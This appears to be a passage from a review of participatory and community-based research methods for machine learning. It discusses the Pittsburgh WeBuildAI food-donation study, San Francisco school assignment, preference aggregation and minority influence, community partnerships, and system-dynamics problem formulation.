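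Lee and colleagues began with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions. Those who were not staff had answered an email from the non-profit, and all but one of the participants were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the non-profit had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about the delivery service to judge its trade-offs. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

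Each participant began with 40 to 50 comparisons between invented recipients, who were described by eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last donation. Most participants then wrote a scoring rule by giving points to each factor, and 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 comparisons. Finally, participants compared the model fitted to their answers with their own rule, without being told which was which. They reviewed the cases where the two disagreed and chose one to represent them. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) reports that the fitted models predicted people's answers with roughly 90 per cent accuracy.

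Writing rules and making comparisons sometimes produced different values. One member of staff wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but her comparisons favoured short journeys, because making them led her to think about daily operations. She kept the model fitted to her comparisons, since she considered travel time more important in practice. A man from a recipient organisation kept his own rule because he believed that policy should follow from principles, although the rule predicted only 76 per cent of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90 per cent. Letting participants inspect the models and choose between them therefore improves on the basic method, since predictive accuracy can't determine which values a person should be held to.

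For each donation, every model ranked all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. Participants also helped decide how many votes each group should have. On average they gave the staff 46 per cent, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. The staff got the largest share mainly because they knew the whole operation. Only three staff were in the study, so each had about 15 votes out of 100, while each person from a recipient organisation had three. The final algorithm also included models of the eight people who had left before the session in which the others checked their models.

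Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018. They measured inequality between recipients with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone gets the same and 100 if one recipient gets everything. The index fell from 68 under the human dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. The half of recipients who had received least got about 20 per cent of donations instead of 5. The median journey fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, and more of the food went to poor areas.

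These are good results, but the comparison can't separate the effect of participation from the effect of using an algorithm at all. The dispatchers tended to pick recipients they remembered, and any software that took account of recent donations would probably have spread the food better. Choosing recipients at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32. A fairer test would compare the algorithm with one the researchers wrote themselves from the same eight factors. The test was also a simulation, and the non-profit had not yet used the system.

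The better evidence for participation is how it affected the people involved. Participants thought the algorithm was fair because so many groups had shaped it, and eight became more sympathetic to the organisation. Staff learned that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour large or medium-sized recipients, and that volunteers cared less about driving time than staff had assumed. One volunteer lost some trust in the organisation when she saw how little weight its staff put on poverty and food access, though this is arguably a success too, because she learned what she disagreed with.

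The researchers kept control of several important choices. They drew the eight factors from earlier interviews with stakeholders, keeping only those that came up often and had reliable data. They also chose the type of model, the measures of success and the Borda count, after testing reactions to the Borda count in a workshop with five participants. The non-profit had already decided that it wanted a matching algorithm. A human dispatcher still makes the final choice from the top twelve recommendations, and almost all participants welcomed this. One said that a computer will never know that the people at a certain place love peaches and make peach pies.

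### Options that nobody wants

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, describe a less encouraging case from San Francisco. In 2011 the city's school district began letting families rank as many of its 72 elementary schools as they liked. An algorithm then assigned places to satisfy the rankings as far as capacity allowed. The district hoped for diverse classrooms and equal access to good schools, but families found the system hard to navigate, and it made segregation worse. In 2018 the district's board voted to redesign it. The algorithm makes decisions by combining preferences, though without machine learning, and the district used it for years.

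Robertson and Salehi, who interviewed parents and studied the district's documents, dispute the assumption that people arrive with fixed preferences. Parents put their rankings together from school tours, scattered websites and conversations with other parents, and well-off white parents said that their circle wanted the same few schools. The rankings also left out some of what mattered to families. A parent without a car might rank a distant school low because there was no bus, and the algorithm would treat this as if the parent disliked the school. A ranking of existing schools also cannot express the demand of the district's African American Parent Advisory Council for good programmes in poor neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their community to get them.

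Giving every child their first choice would not have achieved the district's goals either. Schools would still have been heavily segregated. The district gave priority to children from the areas with the lowest-performing schools. Most of the eligible children got their first choice, but many still enrolled in under-served schools.

Only part of this counts against WeBuildAI. San Francisco's families were competing for places for their own children, while the participants in Pittsburgh were mostly judging how a shared rule should treat other people. The evidence on segregation is therefore more a warning about adding up private wants than about asking people what a rule should be. Robertson and Salehi suggest that families could weight factors such as distance and language programmes, or say which children should have priority, and they cite the food project as a model. They think elicitation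 can build trust where stakeholders have roughly equal power and resources.

Better elicitation could probably reduce the burden of researching 72 schools, and perhaps some of the influence of reputation, but it can't create a good school where there isn't one. A "none of these" button would usefully record parents' unmet demand, but the district would still have to find the money and agree to spend it. Robertson and Salehi therefore also want public deliberation, supported by tools that let families see what a change would do. District officials already had such help in 2014, when a doctoral student's simulations persuaded them to reject a proposal that would have given local children priority over those from underserved areas.

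### What averaging does to a minority

A method may record everyone's preferences accurately and still combine them badly. Noothigattu and colleagues used answers from the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They fitted a set of weights to each participant's answers, then averaged the weights across participants. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how this averaging affects a minority.

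Their model has two groups, each with identical members. Think of each group's weights as an arrow, with all arrows the same length. If the cases to be decided are spread evenly in every direction, the chance that two groups disagree about a random pair of options is the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees. The average arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. The minority's share of the disputed cases is then:

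angle between majority and average / angle between majority and minority

Under the formula, a minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the disagreement deepens. A minority of 30 per cent wins about 26 per cent of disputes when the arrows are at right angles and about 13 per cent when they are 150 degrees apart.

This happens when everyone is honest. If people misreport their weights to get their way, the majority can always exaggerate just enough to make the average match its true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a pair of reports that neither would gain by changing. When the groups are close in size and almost directly opposed, no such pair of reports exists.

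The result about honest groups is more troubling in practice, because people can exaggerate successfully only if they know roughly what everyone else is reporting. Lee and colleagues also argue that lying would gain people little in their system, since each model affects many decisions that nobody can foresee. They have not tested this, and the argument would be less convincing for a citywide vote with organised campaigns.

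WeBuildAI uses a Borda count instead of averaging weights, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. But a Borda count doesn't guarantee a minority any influence either. With only two options it is the same as a majority vote, so if everyone has an equal vote, a united minority would lose every dispute. It works better with hundreds of recipients to choose from, because a compromise like Midtown is more likely to exist.

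It is also debatable whether a minority should win in proportion to its numbers. This seems a reasonable standard for handing out food, where groups can take turns over many days, but it is a poor one for basic rights, which should not depend on a group's size.

If proportionality is the aim, a different rule for combining weights can achieve it. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes the incentive to lie, but in the two-group model the median is always the majority's weight. Random dictatorship picks one participant at random and uses that person's weights. Participants then do best by reporting honestly, and the minority gets its exact share on average, but critics object to leaving momentous decisions to chance. Wojtowicz and colleagues have largely answered this objection by proving that a single fixed model can give each participant the same expected benefit as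 the lottery, or arbitrarily close to it.

They also derive rules that maximise total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. They summarise a system as a list of numbers, ψ, which records how much more or less of each feature its choices deliver on average than a coin toss would. A participant's benefit is then *w*·ψ. Someone still has to decide how much harm is too much, and a community could do that. But ψ contains only the chosen features, so if evening opening isn't one of them, a limit on harm doesn't protect people who can't reach a pantry before it closes.

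### People and models as stand-ins

In Pittsburgh, pantry staff spoke for the people who received the food, and fitted models then voted on the staff's behalf. Practical pressures explain much of this reliance on stand-ins. A researcher on a resource-allocation project told Delgado and colleagues that "you can't have people constantly voting like 100 times a day". Another, in industry, looked for colleagues who came from the affected group. Such colleagues can catch problems that are obvious to anyone with their background, but they now work at a technology company and may otherwise have little in common with the people they represent.

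A human stand-in can at least respond to an unexpected question, or admit ignorance and ask the people they represent, while a fitted model can only apply its weights. But researchers can check a model against a person's new answers, as they did in Pittsburgh. Checking a human stand-in means asking the people concerned, and a team that can do that has little need for a stand-in.

Models also go out of date. On the resource-allocation project, some people first favoured whatever was close to them, then wondered after more comparisons whether they should care about poverty. The researcher compared fitting their values to "trying to hit a moving target". If the comparisons themselves make people think again, early answers may be a poor guide to their considered views, and a model that keeps voting for years will not reflect any later change of mind. Letting people update their models, as Lee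 and colleagues planned, would solve much of this if people had the time. It would not help when researchers use language models to generate the answers of imaginary users, a practice Delgado and colleagues mention, because no stakeholder has given any answers to update.

### Recent variants

Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, present a way to combine the views of a community and its physicians, which they hope will make CBPR projects faster. A language model turns two descriptions of the same medical case, one from each point of view, into lists of numbers. A small neural network produces a score from each, and the system blends them:

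combined score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

The system then converts the combined score into a prediction, such as whether a patient will keep taking a medicine. It learns α from feedback. When α is 1, only the community's view counts; when it is 0, only the physicians' view counts.

The test used 10,000 synthetic cases and no live participants. The simulated community commented on every case, but some of its answers were wrong at random. The simulated physicians commented on only a few cases and leaned towards predicting that patients would take their medicine. As the community's feedback grew noisier, α moved towards the physicians, and as the physicians grew more biased, it moved towards the community. When only one side's feedback was unreliable, α tended to go almost all the way to the other side. Predictions were most accurate with α between about 0.4 and 0.6,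 so the system had learned from feedback to win approval even when this made its predictions somewhat less accurate.

An explicit α is useful because people can see it and argue about it. But PiPrO learns its value, and a partnership might prefer to negotiate it. The simulation also assumes that each case has one correct answer and that the community departs from it only by mistake. Real community members disagree for good reasons, and the method could treat their disagreement as noise and reduce their influence. No one has tried the method with real people, so whether this would happen is unknown.

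*Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (Simson, Draxler and colleagues, 2025) asked the public about more than weights. Its 517 participants, mostly unpaid visitors to a music website, gave views on eight choices in building a system to predict who has public health insurance in the United States. The choices included whose data to use, whether race and sex should be features, how complex the model should be and which errors matter most when judging fairness. Participants could also suggest an alternative or say they didn't understand a question. For each question, fewer than 10 per cent said they didn't understand it.

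The researchers then built all 16,352 models that the design choices allowed. The most popular model came close to the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal performance across racial groups. Its supporters wanted to keep data on every group, which is better practice than many published studies follow. But the second most popular choice of data was to use data on white people only. Simson and colleagues suspect that the wording of the question influenced this result, and they had included the harmful option to see how people would respond. The system was also hypothetical, so nobody would be affected by the result.

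One suggestion is to let the public rule options out and leave developers to choose among the rest. This would give participants more control than a vote on weights does. With housing software that ranks families, for example, tenants could forbid the city to use past evictions as a feature. They could forbid the ranking itself only if the city had included that among the options.

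## Forming a research partnership with a community

A CBPR partnership starts before anyone has drawn up a list of options, and the partners first agree on who will draw it up. They also settle who takes part, who gets paid and who may use the data. In the Detroit heat study, though, researchers chose a diary before the partnership existed, so the community partners had to work with one they considered too complicated. A machine-learning team that has already promised its funder a risk score puts its partners in the same position.

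### What the partners settle before there is a model

Researchers usually make contact through an organisation that people already trust, such as a tenants' association, a clinic or a church, which spares residents from having to judge a stranger's intentions on their own. One intermediary told Cooper and Zafiroglu that building a relationship with "a trusted partner, a convener" had been crucial. Some interviewees worked with existing groups instead of forming new ones, to balance power. An existing association can leave the project and still have a purpose, unlike a panel that researchers assembled for it.

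A partner's name on a proposal is weak evidence of a partnership, however. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 53 people, about half computing researchers and half members or advocates of communities that AI systems affect. Researchers had listed one participant's organisation as a collaborator in a funding proposal without ever contacting it. Other participants had found that researchers valued them while setting up a project but lost interest once it was running, and some felt unable to pull out.

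Written roles and decision rights are meant to prevent this. In the housing project, the agreement might require the tenants' association's approval for the purpose and the data, give the association a joint say over the threshold, and leave the programming to the engineers. The engineers would then also know what they can decide without calling a meeting. The workshop report adds that partners should be free to leave at any time and should have some recourse if the project harms them. One participant had done an unpaid review of a paper about sex workers and explained in detail the harm it could do, but the paper was published with none of the suggested changes. Because the reviewer had already been consulted, only a right to delay or veto publication would have helped.

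A community advisory board gives its members a regular chance to object, so consultation continues after the first workshop. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, has panels of veterans who give researchers continuous feedback. *Toward Community-Based Natural Language Processing (CBNLP)* (Pillai, Griffin and colleagues, 2023) recommends terms for board members that include a fee, a confidentiality agreement and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Confidentiality protects patients' records, but a broad agreement could also stop a tenant from telling her neighbours what the city is planning. The terms should therefore specify what members may report back, because they need to talk to their community to represent it.

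Paying community partners is meant to keep researchers from relying on free labour and to include people who can't afford to volunteer. But pay can also put pressure on people. Workshop participants pointed out that someone who needs money to feed a family may not be free to refuse when researchers offer to buy personal data. Paying people for their time, whether or not they agree to what the researchers ask, would reduce this pressure. Some partners may prefer authorship, but public credit is worthless or even dangerous to others, so researchers have to ask partners what they want.

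Without training, community members may not understand what they are voting on. One of Cooper and Zafiroglu's intermediaries found that people responded to the term "automated decision-making" by asking, "what is that and why is it relevant to me?" Pillai and colleagues suggest writing tutorials with community members and starting from familiar tools, such as the autocomplete in an email program. They also warn that patients may feel uneasy about contradicting a doctor, which a tutorial will not fix. Researchers need training too, for example in how the housing office treats people or why a family might leave a question blank.

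Finally, the partners need written terms on who stores the data, who may reuse it, who sees drafts and whose names go on the paper. Communities often complain that researchers take information away and that they next hear of it in a journal, if at all. The terms are meant to prevent this. The workshop report recommends collecting only essential data and often limiting access to what a project produces. That conflicts with the habit in machine learning of releasing datasets for anyone to use, so the partners should settle this before they collect any data.

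### Two proposals for machine learning

In *Applying a community-engaged participatory machine learning model*, Asabor, Aneni and colleagues (2024) write for community psychologists, many of whom already do participatory research and might now want to use predictive algorithms. They propose three principles. The first is shared decision-making, including in setting priorities, formulating the problem, choosing the model's assumptions and interpreting the patterns it finds. The second is reflexivity (examining how one's own background affects the work) and structural humility (recognising how little an outsider may understand about the institutions that shape other people's lives). The third is flexibility and adaptability.

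Flexibility is probably harder to honour than shared decision-making or reflection. A team can share decisions at a meeting and reflect in private, but changing the project's direction may mean going back to the funder and the ethics board. Shared decision-making also needs a rule for settling disagreements, because without one, the side that controls the money and the servers will tend to get its way.

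Pillai and colleagues offer something closer to a working plan. Natural language processing is software that handles text, which in health care includes doctors' notes and messages from patients. Clinicians normally help to label this text, and patients seldom do. Pillai and colleagues want teams to include patients as "experts by experience" alongside the clinicians. They describe five degrees of involvement at each of five stages, from raw data to deployment. Three of the stages look like this:

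| Degree | Choosing the data | Choosing the model | Deploying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Researchers explain where the data come from | Researchers describe the candidates | Researchers describe risks and benefits |
| Consult | Researchers ask for concerns about the sources | Researchers ask for opinions | Researchers ask whether the tool would be useful |
| Involve | Both sides discuss each source's assumptions | Both sides discuss alternatives | Both sides discuss fairness and possible failures |
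| Collaborate | Members help select the sources as partners | Both sides weigh the trade-offs | Both sides test and refine the tool |
| Empower | Members vote on the sources | Members vote on the model | Members set goals and make decisions |

An advisory board is their example of the middle degree, "involve". A team would reach the fourth degree by training community members as co-researchers. A project that cites its advisory board as proof of shared power may therefore be overstating how much power it shares, as Arnstein's ladder would also suggest.

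Pillai and colleagues write that the partners should agree on the problem before any technical work begins, but the first of the five stages in their scheme is raw data. A team could reach the top degree at every stage without ever asking the community whether the software should exist. The scheme is also a proposal that they did not test, so we don't yet know whether patients would want to vote on a choice of model, or whether their votes would improve it.

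### How researchers find their partners

Kim and colleagues examined how 37 AI projects had recruited participants. They chose the projects for variety, including ImageNet and the Moral Machine, so their counts are better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is. Researchers made the first contact in 24 projects and participants did so in five. In another four, researchers and participants were hard to tell apart. Whoever makes the first contact usually also proposes the research question, so a community that waits to be contacted will mostly hear about problems that interest researchers.

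Of the 37 projects, 22 recruited participants through organisations, the most common route. Seventeen used social media, advertisements and similar channels, ten used personal networks and six used events, with some projects using several routes. Twenty-four projects recruited people who would use the system, but only 14 recruited people it would make decisions about. Only 17 projects explained how they had recruited every group that took part.

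To learn what the papers had left out, Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers, four at universities and one at a non-profit. All five relied heavily on personal networks, and one said that "a lot of it is vibes". Their answers suggest that the figure of ten projects is too low, and that some of the partnerships recorded as organisational began with a friend of a colleague.

The interviewees had practical reasons for working this way. They found it harder to get funding for community projects than for defence and security, and they needed enough to pay the partner as well as themselves. Someone senior had to spend time finding a problem of the right size for a student, and several people then had to build and test prototypes. Trust was another barrier because, as the interviewee at the non-profit pointed out, researchers inherit the consequences of their university's past treatment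 of a community. Several interviewees also needed a technical contribution to publish, but the problem a community most wants solved may only require ordinary software. One interviewee suggested that researchers who want to do good without this work might do better to contribute to open-source projects.

A mutual acquaintance removes some of these obstacles, since somebody has already vouched for the researcher. Cold outreach was much less reliable. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local non-profits without getting a single collaboration. The interviewee at the non-profit still kept making cold calls, because relying on friends meant "talking to the same people with the same interests". Researchers who rely on personal networks will miss groups with no contacts at a university, which are likely to be groups they know little about.

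Kim and colleagues recommend building relationships before there is a project, such as by volunteering with local groups or holding regular events where they can meet researchers. One interviewee's network had become well enough known that "sometimes people find us". Building such a network would do more than better advertising to encourage community groups to bring their own questions to researchers. It also takes years, which suits a professor with a permanent post better than a student with three years of funding. A good introduction doesn't guarantee that a tool will stay in use, as three of the five interviewees had worked on tools that non-profits were no longer using after the handover. All the interviewees were researchers from the team's own circles, so community groups might give a different account of why they don't answer emails.

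### Who speaks for a community

A researcher who contacts a tenants' association will probably hear from its chair. The chair is a gatekeeper, someone who can introduce outsiders to a community or keep them out. Gatekeepers can protect people from bad research, but they also choose whom the researcher meets, and they may have interests of their own. For example, a chair who hopes for a city grant might be slow to introduce the tenants who are angriest with the city.

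Researchers can make a partnership less representative by returning to whoever was helpful last time. Participants in the Venkatasubramanian workshop described how the same few people come to stand for a whole group, sometimes because their views suit the researchers. In other cases, nobody from the group speaks. Chancey Fleet, whom the workshop's report cites, has discussed how people cite the needs of blind people to justify the spread of face recognition without consulting them.

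The World Wide Dishes project brought gatekeepers into its research team. It built a food dataset that developers can use to test what AI systems know about dishes that rarely appear on the web. Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *The Human Labour of Data Work*, describe how a researcher at Oxford, originally from South Africa, started the project in 2023 and recruited co-organisers through professional contacts. The co-organisers then recruited "community ambassadors", who came from the regions they covered or had close ties there. By the end of April 2024 the project had collected 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages.

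The ambassadors passed on invitations and also helped make the project easier to take part in. During testing they reported that people could read the consent form, which Oxford's ethics reviewers had approved, but couldn't understand it. The organisers and ambassadors then wrote a short version together and linked it to the full one. Ambassadors also asked for a website that would work on slow mobile networks, and the project moved its conversations to WhatsApp because contributors already used it. One ambassador, who had helped run free classes in Lagos for more than six years, thought people trusted the project because of that work. Another posted repeatedly on social media with disappointing results, then began writing to people individually.

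Working through ambassadors improves access, since they could change the project as well as recruit for it, but it does less to make the contributors representative. Most of the organisers who wrote the account are machine-learning researchers, and they often recruited friends and relatives. The website's leaderboard listed 85 dishes from four contributors for Algeria and 33 dishes from one contributor for the Philippines. That one person may know a great deal about Filipino food, but a user of the dataset could easily assume that their dishes represent the whole country.

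Nigeria led the same table with 103 dishes, yet an ambassador noticed that the Hausa, one of the country's three major ethnic groups, were under-represented. She asked a Hausa acquaintance to share the website with others. Local knowledge clearly helped, because a researcher in Oxford looking at the national total would have had no reason to suspect a gap. But the correction also depended on one ambassador happening to notice the gap and know the right person. A partnership could make such corrections more reliable by listing the groups it expects to hear from and checking the list as it goes.

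The project had no money to pay contributors, which affected who took part. Some ambassadors became selective about whom they approached because they were asking friends and family to work for nothing. Hall and colleagues acknowledge their unease about this. Their evidence is project documents and the written or recorded reflections of nine organisers, all of whom had also served as ambassadors. This is good evidence of how much work the ambassadors did, but contributors might describe the trust between themselves and the ambassadors differently.

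Better recruitment doesn't remove disagreement and may reveal more of it. Workshop participants gave the example of social media, where funders support work to add minority languages to large platforms, while some people in the communities that speak them want to use the platforms less or build alternatives. A researcher who finds one enthusiastic partner could spend years helping to add a language without learning that others in the community want something else.

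Pillai and colleagues accept that an advisory board may not represent its community, and recommend recruiting more diverse members. They also consider how to weigh patients' views against clinicians', and suggest that a model trained on extensive surveys could classify people as experts by profession, experts by experience, both or neither. This seems a mistake, because who counts as an expert is one of the most contentious decisions in a partnership, and a patient classed as a non-expert would find it harder to challenge a model's decision than a committee's. The partners would do better to decide openly how many seats and votes each group gets, as participants in the Pittsburgh food project helped to do.

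### When the community runs the work itself

Queer in AI, a volunteer organisation of queer people who work in or study AI, had a president and officers for its first two years. Its organisers came to think it "reductive and impossible" for one person, or even a group, to represent people so varied (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, *Queer In AI*, 2023). Prominent queer activists also face harassment campaigns, and volunteers were short of time. The organisation therefore dropped the hierarchy and made it easy for any member to become an organiser.

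Most of the planning happens in the same online channels where members chat about pets and travel. Of the 49 active channels, 45 are public, and the other four are closed because members discuss personal information there. Anyone in the community can read a discussion about a programme and join in. Members can do less for a while without resigning. The organisation has grown to about 870 members in more than 47 countries.

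One strength of open organising is that nobody has to claim to speak for everybody. But influence may still go to those with the most free time, and Queer in AI does have core organisers with more experience and duties than the rest. Open organising would also be awkward for an outside partner, who needs someone with the authority to sign or refuse an agreement. Queer in AI's members are mostly academics, with about a fifth working in industry. They know far more about AI than most of the queer people whom a content filter might silence, and may not want the same things.

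Open channels also exclude people who can't safely be seen using them. Organisers from Turkey, Colombia and India told Ovalle and colleagues that activism in their countries concentrates on survival and basic rights, and that being openly queer in a scientific career can seem beyond a luxury. For people who can't take that risk, a trusted intermediary who can pass on messages anonymously may be better. This is a point in favour of gatekeepers, though Queer in AI was right to distrust them in other respects.

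### People whom no organisation represents

Some people have no association to join. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about "secondary stakeholders", people who influence AI systems without a direct contract. This group includes anyone whose writing has ended up in training data. Ajmani and colleagues argue that to participate meaningfully, people must be informed, then consent, then have some power over the outcome, with each step depending on the one before.

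At this scale, even the first step fails. A researcher who trains models on public datasets writes blog posts to tell people how developers use their data, but cannot know whether the right people read them. A volunteer moderator of an online community knew that developers were training language models on her work and objected, but she could refuse only by leaving a community she cared about. She said many of her fellow moderators had not thought about it at all.

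CBPR can address part of this problem. It begins with a community whose members feel some connection, and the moderators of one website could be such a community even if everyone who writes on the web could not. People can also organise afterwards. One of the interviewees, a refugee who had moderated violent videos from a war in her home country, set up a support group for others who had done the same job, and a group like that could become a partner. But millions of scattered writers will not form an advisory board. For them, Ajmani and colleagues look to regulation and to platforms that ask for consent by default, neither of which CBPR can replace.

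Projects still avoid involving patients, although they are a more manageable case. Many of Cooper and Zafiroglu's intermediaries found it harder to involve people affected by a system's predictions than people who would use it. One asked "who cares enough to be part of it in the first place?", and another doubted that innovation should depend on consensus. Although it is fair not to press an indifferent person into a meeting, indifference is a poor reason to stop looking for participants, because a person may have no interest in algorithms and a strong interest in whether the hospital will treat her.

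No board can represent everyone, so a partnership shouldn't claim that its board does. Twelve tenants on a board can speak as twelve informed people with the power to block a bad decision, which is valuable even if the other tenants never elected them. To check whether their views are unusual, the partners could survey several hundred more tenants, using the elicitation methods that work badly on their own. The board would write the questions, including one about whether the city should rank families at all. Before seeing the answers, the partners should agree on who will give way if the survey contradicts the board.

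## Setting the problem and the goals together

When a board asks whether the city should rank families at all, it is taking part in problem formulation, the stage on which most later decisions depend. Suppose the city chooses to predict which applicants will pay their rent on time. Tenants can correct the data and argue about the threshold, but the software will still favour families with steady incomes over those who most need a cheap flat. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), a guide for organisations without large technical teams, therefore advises them to seek public input while they are still conceiving a project and can rethink it.

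### One service, two targets

The standard example comes from American health care, where organisations used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, because its designers assumed that sicker people cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that this disadvantaged Black patients. Many had worse access to care and so had spent less on it than equally ill white patients, which led the software to rate them as healthier than they were.

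Suppose a programme has one place left. Mr Hill has four serious chronic conditions and cost his insurer $14,000 last year. Mrs Reed has five and cost $8,000, because the nearest clinic is an hour away and she often goes without treatment. If the programme uses a model that predicts cost, Mr Hill gets the place, but if it uses one that predicts need, measured by the number of serious conditions, Mrs Reed does. Making the cost model more accurate would not help her, since her costs will probably still be lower.

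Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) argue in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* that the designers would probably have avoided the mistake if African Americans with experience of the health system had helped to formulate the problem. This is plausible because someone who has gone without care knows why her spending is low. But nobody has tested the claim, and participation would have helped only if the designers had told participants that they were using cost as the measure. A board that heard only that the software would "find high-risk patients" might well have approved it.

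### Drawing the problem before choosing a model

Martin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, propose that communities and developers use system dynamics, a method for modelling how causes feed back on one another over time. Jay Forrester developed it in the 1950s to explain swings in companies' inventories and orders, which turned out to come from managers overlooking the effects of their own decisions. When Forrester later modelled cities, critics objected that the model contained its makers' assumptions and neglected residents' views, and practitioners responded by involving residents in the modelling. In community-based system dynamics, community members learn to use the tools themselves rather than only supplying facts to an outside expert.

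The group begins by agreeing on what is going wrong. In their longer companion paper, *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) recommend drawing a graph of how some quantity has changed, with one line for the future people want and another for the future they fear. Choosing which quantity to plot is already a decision about goals. A city might plot the number of applications its staff process each week, while tenants might plot the number of families who lose their homes.

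Members then learn a simple notation. An arrow between two quantities means one affects the other. A plus sign means they move in the same direction, other things being equal, and a minus sign means they move in opposite directions. Two short strokes mark a delay. A chain of arrows that returns to its starting point forms a loop. A loop with no minus signs, or an even number of them, is reinforcing and amplifies a change. A loop with an odd number is balancing and counteracts the change.

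Suppose the city plans to turn down anyone with a recent eviction. The tenants might draw these two loops:

- recent evictions → (+) rejected applications → (+) families in flats they can't afford → (+) missed rent → (+) recent evictions
- missed rent → (+) emergency grants → (−) missed rent

The first loop is reinforcing. The rule treats an eviction as a sign that a family is a bad risk, but it also keeps the family in the kind of flat that led to the eviction. The second loop is balancing, and its strength depends on how much money the grants provide.

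A diagram like this can't tell anyone how large the effects are, so the group next builds a stock-and-flow model. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, such as the number of families with a recent eviction on record. Flows add to it or drain it. Let *R* be the stock, *N* the number of families who join it each year and *d* the share who leave it each year because their last eviction is now too old to count. Then:

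*R* next year = *R* + *N* − *dR*

The stock stops changing when *N* equals *dR*, or *R* = *N*/*d*. In this invented example, 100 families join each year and 20 per cent leave, so *R* stays at 500. After the city introduces its rule, more of these families are evicted again, which restarts the clock for them, so only 10 per cent leave each year. The stock rises to 550 after one year and 595 after two, and approaches 1,000.

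The group can now test changes to the system before anyone makes them. For example, they might find that a larger grant fund would halve the number of families who join.

| Policy | Families joining per year | Share leaving per year | Long-run number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule on evictions | 100 | 20% | 500 |
| Rule on evictions | 100 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Rule and larger grant fund | 50 | 10% | 500 |
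| Larger grant fund, no rule | 50 | 20% | 250 |

The group asks only at this point whether a predictive model would help. A more accurate ranking of applicants would not change any of these numbers while the rule stays in place. A model that predicts which families are about to miss their rent might help the fund reach them sooner, but this is a different product with a different target. The group might also decide that more money would help the fund more than a model would.

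Modellers can include a factor even when nobody has data on it. Martin and colleagues point out that omitting it amounts to assuming its effect is zero, which is probably the worst guess available. The group can use members' estimates and vary them. If the rule reduced the share who leave only from 20 to 19 per cent, the long-run number would be about 526, and the grant fund would matter far more than the rule. The tenants and the city would then know which number to measure.

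Martin and colleagues demonstrate the simulation with a simplified model of a lender. Its borrowers belong to two groups that differ only in their chance of paying off a loan, 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other. The researchers simulated 20 years of lending and changed the lender's policy in year 10, either halving the credit score that borrowers needed or giving people with lower scores longer to repay. The gap between the groups' average credit scores widened under the lower threshold, much as it did with no change of policy. With longer loans, both groups' scores improved, and the group less likely to repay gained more, although a gap remained. Both policies raised the lender's profits by almost the same amount, so a lender who looked only at profit would have had no reason to prefer the longer loans.

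*Locality of technical objects* (2022) reports a compatible result from another model of lending, in which changing the social conditions behind the data could produce equality even where constraining the algorithm could not. Both results come from simulations, so they show that the choice of problem can matter more than the tuning of the algorithm, but not how often it does. Martin and colleagues' lending model also depends on what they chose to measure. Longer loans can cost borrowers more in interest, and some borrowers may care about that more than about their credit scores. Martin and colleagues ask whether financial well-being would be a better measure, but no borrowers helped them choose.

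The community's part in building machine learning remains a proposal. Other researchers have used community-based system dynamics to study child health, food supplies and mental health, but neither of the two papers reports a community that drew its feedback loops and then built or refused a predictive model. Martin and colleagues warn that the work is painstaking, and leave open how a company with customers worldwide could do it. They also warn that a precise diagram of a group's vulnerabilities could help someone exploit them. A landlord could use the tenants' diagram this way, so a partnership's data agreement should cover its diagrams too.

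### Medical evacuation in Alaska

More than 80 per cent of Alaska's communities are not connected to a road system. Community health aides and practitioners staff the village clinics, and a patient who needs more care than a clinic can provide has to fly to a hospital. These medical evacuation (medevac) flights are scarce and expensive, and they sometimes crash. Rice, Rasmus and colleagues (2025), in *Community-engaged artificial intelligence*, describe a project that uses CBPR to study who should fly and when, which they consider the hardest clinical decision in rural Alaska.

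They chose the problem partly because it was already a priority for patients and health workers and because tribal organisations manage the service. The problem is also specific to rural Alaska, so a model trained elsewhere would be of little use, and it involves more factors than anyone can easily weigh at once, including a patient's vital signs, the training of the person at the clinic, the weather and the available aircraft. It also suited the researchers because the health system has kept comprehensive records for decades and is a closed system, so they can find out what happened to every patient.

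Alaska Native people operate and govern the Alaska Tribal Health System, and tribes assert their right to control data about their citizens within it. This gives the project a stronger foundation than most, because the institution that would use the software answers to the community. The tenants in the housing example, by contrast, have to persuade a city they don't run. Several of the researchers also work for tribal health organisations, and some are Alaska Native or American Indian themselves. A community advisory board guides the team and helps interpret the results. The board can only advise, but the community also has power through its governance of the health system.

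In this study, researchers plan to build a model that classifies whether a medevac is appropriate. They run a quantitative and a qualitative analysis side by side and then combine them. In the quantitative part, they link medevac patients to their outcomes to find out which kinds of patient benefit most from a fast flight. In the qualitative part, they interview hospital doctors and village health workers about how and why they make their decisions. The interviews help the team choose the model's variables and decide how much weight to give each one.

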